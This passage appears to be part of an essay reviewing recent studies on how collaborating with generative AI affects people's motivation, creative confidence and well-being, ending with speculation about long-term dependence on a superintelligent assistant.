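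Research published in 2026 suggests that how people divide work with AI matters a good deal. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* looked at writing that people could split into an early creative stage and a production stage. Making people passive in the creative stage could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and the effect might be worse for stronger writers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites evidence that people find work more meaningful when they take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. Help that leaves people their own ideas is more like a tool for doing the work than a replacement for it.

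Other results differ from Wu's. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose when they learned with AI, perhaps because it made hard material manageable. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater employee engagement, through more meaningful work and greater creative confidence. But *From humans to AI* describes an experiment in which people who worked with AI gained no significant creative confidence or motivation, while those who worked with another person did.

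None of these repeats Wu's design, in which the drop came when the help stopped. A student can be keener with a patient tutor and still find studying alone duller afterwards. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, the effect on motivation depends on whether workers experience AI as an assistant, a replacement or a means of surveillance. A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't threaten anyone's wages, so it might avoid some of the harm workers feel now, though it would be much harder to do without.

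The participants in these studies used AI for particular tasks and handled the rest of their lives without it. A mathematician whose conjecture AI resolved in October still had to bring up her children and settle her own quarrels. No existing system manages someone's work, money and friendships together for decades, so nobody yet knows whether people who had lived that way would merely find it duller to manage these things themselves, or would no longer know how.
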